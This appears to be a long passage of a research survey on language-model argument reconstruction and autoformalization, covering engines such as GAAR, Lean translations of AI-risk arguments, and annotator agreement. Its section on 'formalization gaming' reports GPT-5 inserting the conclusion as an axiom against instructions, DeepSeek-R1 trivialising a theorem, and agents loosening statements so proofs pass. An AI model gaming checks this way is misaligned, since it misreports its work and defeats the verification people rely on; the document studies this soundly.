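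Even a careful reconstruction can leave a premise unstated. Swoboda and colleagues also reconstruct the argument that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints, such as gaining access to weapons. One premise is that each checkpoint gives people an opportunity to "prevent or mitigate" the risk. The conclusion is that people can prevent it. Mitigating a risk may fall short of preventing it, so the argument needs another premise, which the reconstruction doesn't supply.

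### Engines that add the premises

Two recent systems reconstruct arguments automatically and use a solver to check the result. The earlier one, AAR (Automatic Argument Reconstruction), is the engine that Ryu and colleagues built for *ReviewScore*. Its purpose is to find criticisms in peer reviews of AI papers that rest on false premises, including premises the reviewer didn't state. It works in a loop:

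1. A language model reads the criticism and the paper, then writes a list of premises and a conclusion.
2. The model translates them into first-order logic.
3. A solver checks whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, or if the proof is circular, the model tries again.
4. The model translates a valid version back into English, which makes its logical structure easier to see.
5. A language model judges whether this version is faithful to the criticism. If it isn't, the loop starts again with the judge's comments.

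AAR stops after ten rounds if it hasn't succeeded, but it needed about three on average. On short, technical criticisms, the feedback raised the share of valid reconstructions from 89.5% to 100%, and human annotators' average faithfulness rating from 2.91 to 4.47 out of 5.

Separating the premises also made the criticisms easier to evaluate. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each criticism as a whole, its agreement with human annotators on which ones were misinformed had an F1 score of 0.137. When it judged the premises one by one, the score rose to 0.466, which is still moderate. Connecting premises caused some trouble here too, because many were trivially true. One of the two methods for combining the premise scores was therefore designed to give such premises no weight.

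*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu et al., 2026) extends AAR to arguments of any kind, because AAR tended to distort inductive arguments into deductive ones. The new engine, GAAR (Generalized Automatic Argument Reconstruction), includes instructions for handling induction, analogy and inference to the best explanation. In each case the model adds a connecting premise. The solver is then unlikely to reject the argument, so the faithfulness check matters more. For that check, a judge assesses whether the premises are accurate and whether any are unnecessary or any essential ones missing.

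GAAR also looks for fallacies before it reconstructs an argument. The earlier argument that a system is deceptive because it passed its safety tests and deceptive systems pass them may be a mistake, or its author may be assuming that only deceptive systems pass. If GAAR detects a formal fallacy, it leaves the argument invalid. Hitchcock was unsure about such cases but said that, if pressed, he would treat them as arguments with an implicit assumption and evaluate the assumption.

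### One argument through the engine

Ryu and colleagues demonstrate GAAR on a passage from a debate about abortion. The passage says that people allow contraception, that abortion likewise prevents the development of a potential human being, and that people should therefore allow abortion. It adds that the comparison is even closer for the morning-after pill.

In the first round, the model added two general premises. One was that preventing the development of a potential human being is the morally relevant property. The other was that if two practices share this property and people allow one of them, they should allow the other. The solver found the argument valid. It also removed the premise about the morning-after pill because the proof didn't use it, a step called pruning. Pruning is a good way to remove digressions, but here it removed a detail that the author had included to strengthen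 the comparison.

The judge then rejected the general premises as too broad because they would also cover celibacy. In the second round, the model wrote premises about contraception and abortion only. The first was roughly that if both prevent the development of a potential human being, they are relevantly similar. The second was roughly that if they are relevantly similar and people allow contraception, people should allow abortion. The judge accepted this version.

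The second version stays closer to the author's words, but it is harder to assess because it mentions only the two practices in dispute, which leaves nothing else to test it on. It is close to being a connecting premise. The general premises can be tested on other practices. Celibacy was a poor counterexample to them, since people already allow it. Forced sterilisation is a better one because it also prevents the development of potential human beings, so the general premises would imply that people should allow it. This would show a critic that the argument still has to explain why some ways of preventing a birth are acceptable and others aren't.

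### Perfect validity, uncertain faithfulness

Ryu and colleagues compared GAAR with AAR and with language models that received instructions but no feedback from a solver. To measure faithfulness, they had a language model compare each method's reconstructions with GAAR's and choose the more faithful one. A method that scores 50% did as well as GAAR.

| Method | Valid reconstructions | Share of faithfulness comparisons won against GAAR, without ties |
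|---|---|---|
| GAAR | 100% | – |
| AAR | 100% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.8% | 26.4% |

AAR's results show that a valid reconstruction is not necessarily faithful. All its reconstructions were valid, but it scored lowest on faithfulness. GPT-5.2 was almost level with GAAR on faithfulness, although about a fifth of its reconstructions were invalid. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also the model inside GAAR and could have favoured its own style. A human expert agreed with 89.5% of the judge's decisions in a sample, so a gap of one or two percentage points is weak evidence of a real difference.

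The judge's feedback inside the engine clearly matters. A version of GAAR without a faithfulness check won only 25.3% of its comparisons with the full engine. Ryu and colleagues also trained a smaller model on reconstructions made with and without that feedback, and it improved more on other reasoning tasks when the reconstructions came from the full engine. This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the same judge, although good training data need not be faithful to every author.

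The team used GAAR to build Arguinas, a dataset of 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, newspaper columns, other collections and language models. The average argument has about 270 words and eight premises, and on average 40.94% of the premises are implicit. PEEL's count, given earlier, was of conclusions whose arguments include any implicit premise. The 40.94% partly reflects GAAR's method, because the engine adds a connecting premise whenever it treats an argument as inductive. GAAR's reconstruction of one defence of animal experiments has three premises from the text and two conditionals linking them to the conclusion.

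Ryu and colleagues also infer that language models argue more directly than people, since they leave a smaller share of their premises implicit. The average share was 52% for arguments from the 2010 edition of a debate handbook and 38% for ordinary arguments by GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. But the handbook's arguments are only about a quarter as long as the models', and a short text has to leave more out. The newspaper columns, which are longer than the models' arguments, averaged 42%, so the difference between models and people may be small.

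### Premises written to order

*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) tested whether generated premises help a solver recognise how two statements are related. The 420 pairs of statements came from a collection of short argumentative texts. The first statement supported the second in a third of the pairs, opposed it in another third, and was unrelated to it in the rest. For the related pairs, the language model DeepSeek v3.2 wrote premises to connect the two statements. Other programs translated the statements and premises into propositional logic, which is simpler than first-order logic, and treated phrases with similar meanings as the same. A solver then classified each pair.

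Guessing would give about 33% accuracy. The best accuracy without added premises was 42.6%. Adding one premise raised it to 51.2%, and adding a chain of four raised it to 55.5%. Accuracy fell slightly with longer chains.

DeepSeek was given the right answer before it wrote the premises, so these figures don't show that the system can discover how two statements are related. Feng and Hunter asked it to show why one statement supported or opposed the other, and it wrote no premises for unrelated pairs. Even with this help, the solver misclassified nearly half the pairs. In an earlier paper, *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), Feng and Hunter also had the model write "unhelpful" premises, meant to leave the claim contradicted or unsupported. If a model can write premises for either result, its premises don't show which result the argument's author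 intended.

Longer chains may also be less faithful to what the author meant. In one example from the 2026 experiments, the premise is that landfills produce a lot of odour and the claim is that they are a bad way to handle rubbish. The single-premise version adds that odour is a negative environmental impact, which is probably close to what the author meant. The longer chain adds that odour indicates poor decomposition, that decomposition releases harmful gases, that the gases pollute the air, and that air pollution harms health, though the author may only have disliked the smell. Each extra step gives the solver another premise to use, but it also adds a claim that may be false and that the author never made. Feng and Hunter measured the solver's accuracy but didn't test whether the premises were faithful.

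## Translating prose into formal logic with language models

In engines such as GAAR, a language model translates an argument into formulas before a solver checks it. The translation has several steps, and an error at any of them can change the verdict. This invented passage is short enough to follow all the way through:

> Companies release an AI system only if it passes a safety evaluation. Some systems that would resist shutdown pass the evaluation. So companies will release some systems that would resist shutdown.

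### From three sentences to a verdict

The model first defines the three predicates the passage needs: Released(x), Passes(x) and Resists(x), where x is an AI system. These predicates already simplify the text. Released(x) omits which company released the system and when, and Resists(x) turns a claim about what a system would do into a plain property. Neither simplification matters here, but omitting the company would matter if a fourth sentence said that one company ignores the evaluation.

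Next, the model writes each premise as an axiom, a formula that the solver takes to be true, and writes the conclusion as the formula to test:

```
Axiom 1:     ∀x (Released(x) → Passes(x))
Axiom 2:     ∃x (Resists(x) ∧ Passes(x))
Conclusion:  ∃x (Resists(x) ∧ Released(x))
```

The solver finds a countermodel with a single system that would resist shutdown and passes the evaluation, but that no company releases, so the argument is invalid. Passing is necessary for release, but a company might hold back a system that passes, for example because it costs too much to run.

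In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026), a language model tries to prove the conclusion and then its negation in Lean, and reports "Uncertain" if it can prove neither. "Uncertain" is the right answer for this passage, since the axioms leave open whether companies release the system. But a model that isn't good enough at finding proofs would give the same answer, and a proof assistant like Lean doesn't search for the countermodels that would show that the answer is right.

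Someone still has to interpret the verdict. The author may have reasoned badly or left out the premise that companies release every system that passes, or the model may have mistranslated the text.

A plausible mistranslation here is to read "only if" as "if", which reverses the first axiom. In Lean, the result looks like this:

```
axiom AI : Type
axiom Released : AI → Prop
axiom Passes : AI → Prop
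axiom Resists : AI → Prop
axiom p1 : ∀ x, Passes x → Released x
axiom p2 : ∃ x, Resists x ∧ Passes x
theorem goal : ∃ x, Resists x ∧ Released x :=
  match p2 with
  | ⟨x, r, p⟩ => ⟨x, r, p1 x p⟩
```

The first four lines introduce the vocabulary, and the next two state the premises. The proof takes the system that exists by the second premise and uses the first premise to show that a company releases it. Lean accepts the proof, and the argument now looks valid.

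A model could easily make this mistake when interpreting the passage as a coherent argument, because the reversed axiom is the premise that the argument lacks. Adding it would hide the gap that the check was meant to find.

### Why mathematics is easier

A model that translates a theorem about prime numbers into Lean can use the definition of "prime" in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics for Lean. If the model misuses the definition, the code may not compile, or the translated statement may be false.

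There is no such library for passages about AI. Kim and colleagues point out that a model formalizing ordinary reasoning has to invent its predicates and write all the axioms itself. Lean treats `Resists` as only a name, and the proof above would still work if the predicate were called `Q`. A model can therefore use `Resists` to mean "would resist shutdown" in one axiom and "resisted shutdown in a test" in another.

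Formalizing mathematics can take years. According to Weng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models*, people needed nearly five years to formalize the four colour theorem and more than a decade to formalize Kepler's conjecture about packing spheres. Even rigorous proofs in prose leave out a great deal of logical detail, as Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen note in *Thinking Machines* (2026), so a translator has to reconstruct steps and choose among several plausible formal versions. Translating an AI risk argument involves the same work, but with concepts that nobody has defined precisely.

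### The first systems

Researchers introduced the term "autoformalization" in 2018 for mathematics. In 2022, Wu and colleagues used the language model Codex to translate competition problems into the language of Isabelle, including the olympiad problem described earlier. Mensfelt and colleagues report that Wu's team evaluated the translations by measuring how closely their wording matched reference translations, and by reading selected examples. A translation can closely match the reference wording and still have a different meaning, and reading translations is too slow for large collections.

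In 2023, two systems applied the idea to reasoning in ordinary language. Logic-LM has a language model translate a problem, runs a solver on the result, and returns any error messages to the model so it can correct its syntax. LINC has the model translate the problem several times and takes a majority vote of the answers. A common test for such systems is FOLIO, a collection of short sets of premises, each with a conclusion to classify as true, false or uncertain.

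Early results on hard problems were poor. AR-LSAT is a set of analytical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang et al., 2026) reports that GPT-4 answered 33.3% of them correctly when asked directly, but only 19.6% through Logic-LM. Logic-LM produced a program that ran for only about a third of the questions, and 60% of those programs gave the right answer.

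Translation can also make later models less accurate. In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared five models' direct answers with answers a solver computed from the models' formulas. The solver's effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 34.8% on ProofWriter, a test whose problems are already close to symbolic logic, to a loss of 44.5% on FOLIO. Prose about AI is further from symbolic logic than the problems in either test.

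### From single sentences to a whole textbook

The best models translate single sentences well. In LogicSkills, Rabern and colleagues tested translation separately from inference. Each model received a sentence and a key to what each letter stood for, and Z3 checked whether its formula was equivalent to the correct one. The reasoning model o3 got 95.3% right, and the average across all models was about 70%. The average hardly changed when the sentences contained nonsense words such as "borogove", so the models were probably not relying on world knowledge. About half the wrong formulas were well-formed but had the wrong meaning, so a syntax check would have missed them.

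The key makes the task easier because it supplies the predicates. The 95.3% figure therefore measures how well o3 translates "all", "some", "not" and "if", but not how well it identifies the predicates a text needs.

Ni and colleagues improve reliability on longer problems by making many attempts and discarding the bad ones. For each question, a model drafts a plan in English that lists the entities and how each condition will become a formula. It then writes a program from the plan, and a solver uses the program to test every answer option. Each question has exactly one right answer, so the system discards any program that allows no option or more than one. It then chooses the answer by a vote among the remaining programs. With 20 attempts per question, this filter raised GPT-4's accuracy on AR-LSAT from 45.1% to 78.4%. Among newer models, Kimi-K2.5 scored about 95% with or without the method,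 while DeepSeek-R1 improved from 83.0% to 93.8%.

The filter wouldn't work on prose arguments. An exam question is guaranteed to have one right answer, but an argument may be invalid or have contradictory premises. If a system discarded every translation of the shutdown passage in which the conclusion didn't follow, it would discard the correct one and keep the reversed one.

Whole texts are much harder to translate than single problems. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) translated most of a logic textbook into Lean and tested 17 models on 327 of its definitions, theorems, examples and other items. For each item, a model received the textbook's wording, Lean code for everything the item depended on, and a template with the names to use. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7 tied for the best score, 20.3%. The true success rate is probably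 somewhat higher, because the program that compared each answer with the reference translation rejected some answers it couldn't prove equivalent.

Some models also worked as agents, which could compile their code and revise it over many turns. This helped modestly on single items. On whole subsections, it raised the share of code that compiled but not the share that was correct, and every model scored below 10%. An agent can fix syntax and type errors because the compiler reports them, but the compiler doesn't detect formulas that mean the wrong thing, which were by far the most common fault in code that compiled.

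Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 wrote much of the reference translation, and they often introduced such faults by missing assumptions that the textbook had stated far from where it used them. One agent left out a condition at the end of a long definition, and the resulting rule compiled but permitted unsound inferences. Feng and colleagues discovered the error only after the agent had repeatedly failed to complete a later proof. The agent could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. Human experts spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

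A long report on AI risk creates the same difficulty. For example, Carlsmith's later premises depend on his definition of APS systems and his 2070 deadline, so a model that translates one of those premises in isolation can easily omit both.

### Do models bend the translation to get a proof?

A model that writes both the axioms and the proof could make its task easier by choosing convenient axioms. Kim and colleagues call this "formalization gaming". Under their definition, an unfaithful translation counts as gaming if it allows a proof to compile that a faithful translation wouldn't have allowed, regardless of what the model intended.

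They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from a similar collection called Multi-LogiEval. Each model wrote its axioms, theorem and proof in Lean, and could revise them when the code failed to compile. The researchers ran every problem three times in each of these conditions:

- **Baseline:** The model decides for itself whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain.
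- **Directed:** The prompt asks for a proof that the conclusion is true and, in a separate run, for a proof that it is false. The model may report failure.
- **Nudged:** The prompt is the same, but adds a hint that a literal translation may not be enough and omits the example of a model reporting failure.

If a problem's premises are consistent, a faithful translation can't support proofs in both directions. Success in both directions is therefore a warning sign.

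Between 87% and 99% of the code compiled, but the models rarely forced a proof. In the baseline condition, 94–98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct. In the other two conditions, they reported failure in 40–76% of cases. They proved both directions for 7 to 11 of the FOLIO problems, depending on the model and condition, but most of these problems were themselves faulty. For example, one set of premises states both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't, so any conclusion can be proved from it. After the researchers removed the faulty problems, at most four remained in any condition. On Multi-LogiEval, the models proved both directions for up to 11 problems, partly because of ambiguous questions and partly because of unfaithful translations.

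Nudging may have had some effect. In the nudged condition, 34.7% of the wrong "true" and "false" answers came from unfaithful translations, compared with 16.0% in the other two conditions combined. However, these percentages represent only 17 and 12 cases.

Kim and colleagues report finding no evidence of systematic gaming when a model does everything in one pass. They mainly checked cases where a model had given a wrong answer or proved both directions, though they also sampled some correct answers. A convenient mistranslation that leads to the right answer produces neither sign, and they acknowledge that they may have missed some unfaithful translations.

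They got different results when they split the work into two stages. In the first stage, the model wrote the axioms and the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. In the second stage, it received this code with an instruction not to change it, and had to supply the proof. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 attempts. Two of these involved faulty problems. The other 105 break down as follows:

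| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge that the premises didn't state | 17 |
| A claim with no basis in the premises or common knowledge | 13 |
| An axiom that created a contradiction | 12 |
| Other, including two additions judged faithful | 4 |

GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mostly after failing to find a proof. In 73 of the 88 problems affected, it added an axiom in some runs but not in others, and the runs with additions took more attempts on average. A program can easily detect these additions by comparing the code from the two stages.

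DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the code in the second stage. Its errors were in the first stage, where there was no earlier version to compare against. In one FOLIO problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last Summer Olympics. GPT-5 treated Tokyo and the last Summer Olympics as separate, couldn't connect them, and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then answered "Uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning had already included the observation that this would make the theorem trivial. It answered "True", the expected answer, and the language model that judged the translations missed the error.

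The problem relies on an implicit premise that connects Tokyo with those Olympics. A good reconstruction would state the premise so that readers could check it, but DeepSeek-R1 built it into the translation without stating it. That is harmless in this case, but in an argument about AI, a model could translate "power would help the system achieve its goals" as "the system will seek power", which would hide the main point of dispute.

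The two-stage design may have caused some of the reported errors. In the second stage, GPT-5 couldn't send a bad translation back for correction, so it had to add an axiom or give up. Kim and colleagues illustrate undetected mistranslation with individual cases, which don't show how often it happens.

Both models date from 2025, but Feng and colleagues saw related behaviour in the newer agents that helped translate the textbook. When later agents inherited a faulty definition, they worked around it instead of correcting it. Agents also loosened some statements so much that later results became trivial to prove.

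### Ways to test faithfulness

On a benchmark, researchers can compare a system's answers with the known ones. But Mensfelt and colleagues warn that a correct answer doesn't guarantee a faithful translation, and the medals problem is an example. Arguments about AI risk have no known answers to check against, so someone has to compare the formulas with the text.

One method is back-translation, in which a model turns the formulas into English for comparison with the original. This is probably the easier direction, since Weng and colleagues observe that a formal statement always contains enough information to infer the informal one, while the reverse isn't always true. The reversed axiom in the shutdown example would come back as "companies release every system that passes", and a careful reader would notice the difference. However, a model may rely on predicate names and translate `Resists`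 as "would resist shutdown" even if the axioms use it inconsistently. In making the English sound natural, it may also restore a qualification the formula had lost.

Another method is to translate the same text several times, have a solver check whether the results are equivalent, and treat disagreement as a warning. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the sentence "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a claim about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. Ganguly and colleagues likewise got several different formulas for "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed", which is ambiguous because the hard work may or may not apply to the people who study math. On logical tasks, they found that variation in the structure of the formal programs predicted wrong answers well, scoring above 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and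 1 is perfect.

Agreement between translations is weaker evidence, because the same model may repeat the same misreading. In Ni and colleagues' experiment without the filter, going from 10 attempts to 20 improved accuracy on AR-LSAT by less than one percentage point. A solver can compare two formulas only if they use the same predicates. LogicSkills ensured this with its key, and Feng and colleagues with their templates. Before a solver could compare two free translations of a report on AI risk, someone would have to judge which predicates mean the same thing.

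A language model can also judge faithfulness directly, which takes little effort but is unreliable. Kim and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as their judge and checked 50 of its decisions by hand. It had missed subtle errors in six of them and had flagged some formulas that differed from the reference only in wording. It also failed to flag a case where DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

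Human review is more reliable, but it can take a lot of labor, such as the six person-months spent on one textbook. Mensfelt and colleagues suggest that systems should ask users about ambiguous terms and unstated assumptions during the translation, before a misreading affects everything that follows. This would work well when the author of the text is alive and willing to answer.

Reviewers can also check what the formulas imply instead of reading the formulas. Mensfelt and colleagues describe this method for ontologies, which are formal descriptions of a subject. A program checks that the ontology implies everything it should and nothing it shouldn't. For the shutdown passage, a program could show the author the question "If a system passes the evaluation, will a company always release it?" If she answers no, the reversed axiom is wrong, and she can find this out without knowing any logic.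 The method detects an error only if somebody thinks to test its consequences.

### Revising the formulas and the interpretation together

These tests work best when a passage has one definite meaning to check the formulas against. Often a passage has several possible readings, and trying to formalize it reveals them. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller, who also worked on Gödel's argument, have developed an approach for such cases called "computational hermeneutics", after the study of interpretation. It revises the formulas and the interpretation of the text together. Their papers on it include *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019). *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca* (2020) cites their computer-supported analysis of arguments about climate engineering.

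The literal translation of the shutdown passage is invalid, so an interpreter using joint revision might consider whether the author used "only if" loosely, to mean that companies release a system if it passes and not otherwise. This reading makes the argument valid but also implies that companies release every system that passes. The interpreter then adds formulas for the rest of the author's text and runs the solver again. If the author says elsewhere that a company held back a system that had passed, the solver finds a contradiction, and the interpreter has to give up the loose reading or conclude that the author is inconsistent.

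Perhaps the author also says that competition forces companies to release whatever they are allowed to. The interpreter can then go back to reading "only if" literally and add the claim about competition as a separate premise. The argument is valid again, but now a critic can see that claim and dispute it.

The interpreter in this example considered the same formula that the careless translator wrote, but treated it as a hypothesis about what the author meant and looked for evidence against it.

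The risk is that the interpreter will keep revising until the argument is valid and then stop. This risk shrinks as the interpretation has to fit more text. Three sentences rule out very few readings, but a report as long as Carlsmith's uses its main terms in many places, and the solver may detect a bad reading at any of them.

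## Whether independent reconstructions agree

Two careful interpreters can reconstruct different arguments from the same text. If this happens often, a solver's result for one reconstruction is weak evidence about the text itself.

Readers can agree on what an argument says and still disagree about whether it is right. Thorstad, for example, criticises Carlsmith's argument, but his restatement of the premises stays close to Carlsmith's own. Conversely, two people who both fear AI may find different arguments in the same passage.

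### What to compare and how to count

Two reconstructions can match in four ways:

- **Claims:** Both readers pick out the same statements as parts of the argument.
- **Links:** Both readers connect those statements in the same way.
- **Implicit premises:** Both readers add the same unstated claims.
- **Logical equivalence:** Each version implies the other. One reader may write "the system is capable and deceptive" where another writes two premises, and the versions are still equivalent.

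A simple percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose two readers consider 100 pairs of claims from a report and decide whether the author links each pair:

| | Reader 2: link | Reader 2: no link |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader 1: link** | 10 | 5 |
| **Reader 1: no link** | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 90 pairs. But each reader found links in only 15% of the pairs, so they would often agree on "no link" even if they had guessed. If both guessed at that rate, they would agree on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745 of the pairs. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the readers covered:

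κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each reader had found links in half the pairs, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha (α) extend the idea to more than two readers. By a common convention, values between about 0.4 and 0.6 count as moderate agreement.

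### Stated claims and their links

Readers can agree closely on the main claim of a simple text. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016), by Christian Stab and Iryna Gurevych, reports 97.9% agreement on which sentences contain an essay's major claim, with a kappa of 0.877.

Links are harder. *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025) covers Chinese argumentative essays, *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024) covers essays by school students, and *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German* (2020) covers students' peer reviews of business models. In all three, annotators agreed less on links than on claims:

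| Texts | Claims | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese essays (κ) | 0.95, for boundaries only | 0.68 |
| School students' essays (α) | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Peer reviews (α) | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The projects counted agreement differently, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. The figure for links in the school essays also leaves out claims that only one of the three annotators marked.

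*An Annotated Corpus of Argumentative Microtexts* (Peldszus and Stede, 2016) presents 112 short, dense arguments in German with English translations. Experts annotate the structure of such texts very reliably, but other annotators' results depend heavily on their training and commitment.

A report on AI risk is more like a work of political theory than like a school essay. In *Argumentation in Waltz's "Emerging Structure of International Politics"* (2024), two experts coded an article by the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz. They disagreed on 25% of the segments when applying one part of the coding scheme, which separates data from theory, among other things. For example, Waltz claims that countries with smaller economic bases can more easily become great powers in the nuclear era. One expert coded this claim as data and the other coded it as theory. Someone using PEEL's grammar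 would have to make a similar choice between a factual and a causal premise.

The two experts settled every disagreement by discussion. They attributed many of their differences to unequal experience with the scheme, because the more experienced coder's reading prevailed. That is plausible, but the less experienced coder may also have deferred to the other.

### Unstated premises

Agreement is lower when readers have to supply something the author left out. In Pastor and Oostdijk's study of tweets about vaccination and immigration, three annotators labelled each tweet as having an implicit premise, an implicit conclusion or neither. Pairs of annotators chose the same label 73.4% of the time, but about two thirds of the tweets had neither, so chance alone would produce much of that agreement. Alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.453.

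Even this figure measures only agreement on whether something is missing, not on what it is. For example, one tweet expressed outrage that somebody had been caught using false data to recommend COVID vaccines for children. One annotator added the premise that using false data in this way is outrageous and calls for action, another added that manipulating data while suppressing scrutiny serves an agenda of control, and the third found nothing missing. The first two count as agreeing that the tweet leaves a premise unstated, although they reconstructed different arguments.

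Comparing the added premises directly is difficult because two people can word the same premise differently. Pastor and Oostdijk cite an earlier project in which annotators wrote whatever premises they thought would connect two claims, and the annotators' wording overlapped by only 32%. That figure understates their agreement, but *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts* (2019) notes that the number of premises in that project also varied substantially, which differences in wording alone don't explain.

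Stricter instructions can raise agreement. While Pastor and Oostdijk were developing their guidelines, alpha for agreement on whether anything was missing rose from 0.018 in the first set of tweets to 0.454 in the third. By the third set, annotators had to write out the whole argument and used a narrower definition of which content counted. However, the usefulness of such agreement depends on the rule that produces it. Two readers who always add the connecting premise will agree perfectly without learning anything about what the author assumed.

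### Agreement on texts about AI risk

The strongest reliability figure for AI risk texts comes from the human review of PEEL. Two doctoral students first extracted their own arguments from the thirty summaries, then read PEEL's 200 chains. Both accepted 196 of them without reservation. One or both had reservations about 11 of the 109 chains in an earlier version, so they were evidently willing to object.

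Approving a reconstruction is still a weaker test than producing the same one. The validators in the tweet study, who saw the existing annotations before deciding, agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators agreed with each other. Approval can also hide differences between reconstructions. One of PEEL's reviewers had extracted, as a separate conclusion, AI researcher Andrew Ng's view that AI and the internet would concentrate wealth and power. PEEL had made it a premise for another conclusion, that debates about aligning artificial general intelligence are a distraction. The reviewer considered this reasonable and did not count it as an omission. But PEEL pairs only conclusions, so it would not pair Ng's view on wealth with an opposing one.

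Koçak and colleagues do not report how often the two students' own extractions matched each other or PEEL's, or how often the two worker models agreed when extracting chains. Their agreement figures for the models cover later stages. For existential risk, both workers and the integrator gave the same answer for 86.4% of pairs when judging whether two conclusions conflict. Both workers found a given divergence 74.2% of the time, and they also placed it at the same point in the chains 59.9% of the time.

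These percentages don't correct for chance agreement. In the final output, 82% of the pairs conflict. If each worker marked conflicts at that rate but at random, they would agree on 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70%, of the pairs. An agreement of 86.4% is then a kappa of roughly 0.54. For the debate about AI and human relationships, where the models agreed on 73.1% of pairs and found conflict in 25.7%, the same calculation gives about 0.30. The models therefore agree moderately on whether two conclusions about existential risk conflict, and less well in the debate about relationships.

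There is less evidence for AMTAIR. *Bucknall Case Study*, an appendix to Meyer's thesis, reports that the two people who manually mapped the paper on near-term AI worked independently. It reports that they found the same major causal pathways, sometimes under different names, but that their probability estimates differed by 20–30 percentage points, and it gives no agreement coefficient.

The two maps in the appendix are almost identical, including whole descriptions such as "Non-human caused existential risks, seem unrelated with AI". Two people working separately would be very unlikely to choose so many of the same words. According to the text, one extractor named a node "Corporate_Power", but neither map contains that node, and neither includes any probabilities. The maps therefore can't confirm that the extractions agreed or show how large the differences were. If the reported gap in probabilities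 is right, though, it is a reason to compare structure and numbers separately.

### Three versions of the case for existential risk

Published statements of the case for existential risk also differ, and they show how the choice of premises affects which disputes a reader notices. Their differences don't measure reliability, because the writers had different purposes and were not independently coding one text.

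Carlsmith uses six premises, which run from the feasibility of power-seeking systems to catastrophe. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) uses two: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The first entry in the list by AI Impacts has four steps: (1) people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own; (2) people won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare; (3) people will build or select the systems to be highly competent, which will give the systems the power to achieve their goals; and (4) AI systems will therefore control most of the future and direct it against people's long-run interests.

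Cappelen and colleagues keep their premises short because they sort the ways the premises could fail into four "survival stories". In two, AI never becomes powerful enough, either because the science is too hard or because humanity bans the research. In the other two, powerful AI arrives but doesn't destroy humanity, either because its goals prevent this or because people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

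The table shows where five objections would most naturally fit in each version:

| Objection | Carlsmith | Cappelen and colleagues | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will have much reason to build such systems | Premise 2 | Premise 1, but none of the four stories | Step 1 |
| Governments will ban them | No separate premise; blocks premise 4 | Premise 1, through a ban | Step 1 or 3 |
| People will detect and disable dangerous systems | Premise 4 or 5 | Premise 2, through oversight | Step 3 |
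| Greater competence won't bring enough power | Premise 5 | Premise 1, given their definition of "extremely powerful" | Step 3 |
| Losing power to AI need not be a catastrophe | Premise 6 | Partly settled by definition | Step 4 |

Carlsmith's version is the best of the three for a dispute about incentives, because it gives incentives their own premise. The question of whether a ban could work is easier to find in the version by Cappelen and colleagues. A ban could succeed even if building AI remained feasible and the incentives remained strong, so its success would not refute Carlsmith's first two premises. The AI Impacts version draws attention to whether competence brings power. Its counterarguments are that power takes many forms and that corporations also seem to fit the argument without being an existential risk.

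The conclusions also differ, and neither implies the other. Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction. They exclude a future in which AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Such a future could count as disempowerment under Carlsmith's fifth premise, and readers would then have to decide whether it was a catastrophe under his sixth.

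Even deciding whether two arguments are the same takes judgment. AI Impacts notes that people may treat different arguments in its list as equivalent, depending on their other assumptions.

### Why reconstructions differ

Some differences between reconstructions come from carelessness. While Pastor and Oostdijk were developing their guidelines, one annotator repeatedly wrote several off-topic reconstructions in a row, often towards the end of a set. That annotator did not take part in the final campaign. Most of the later annotators found it excruciating to do the work for more than two hours a day.

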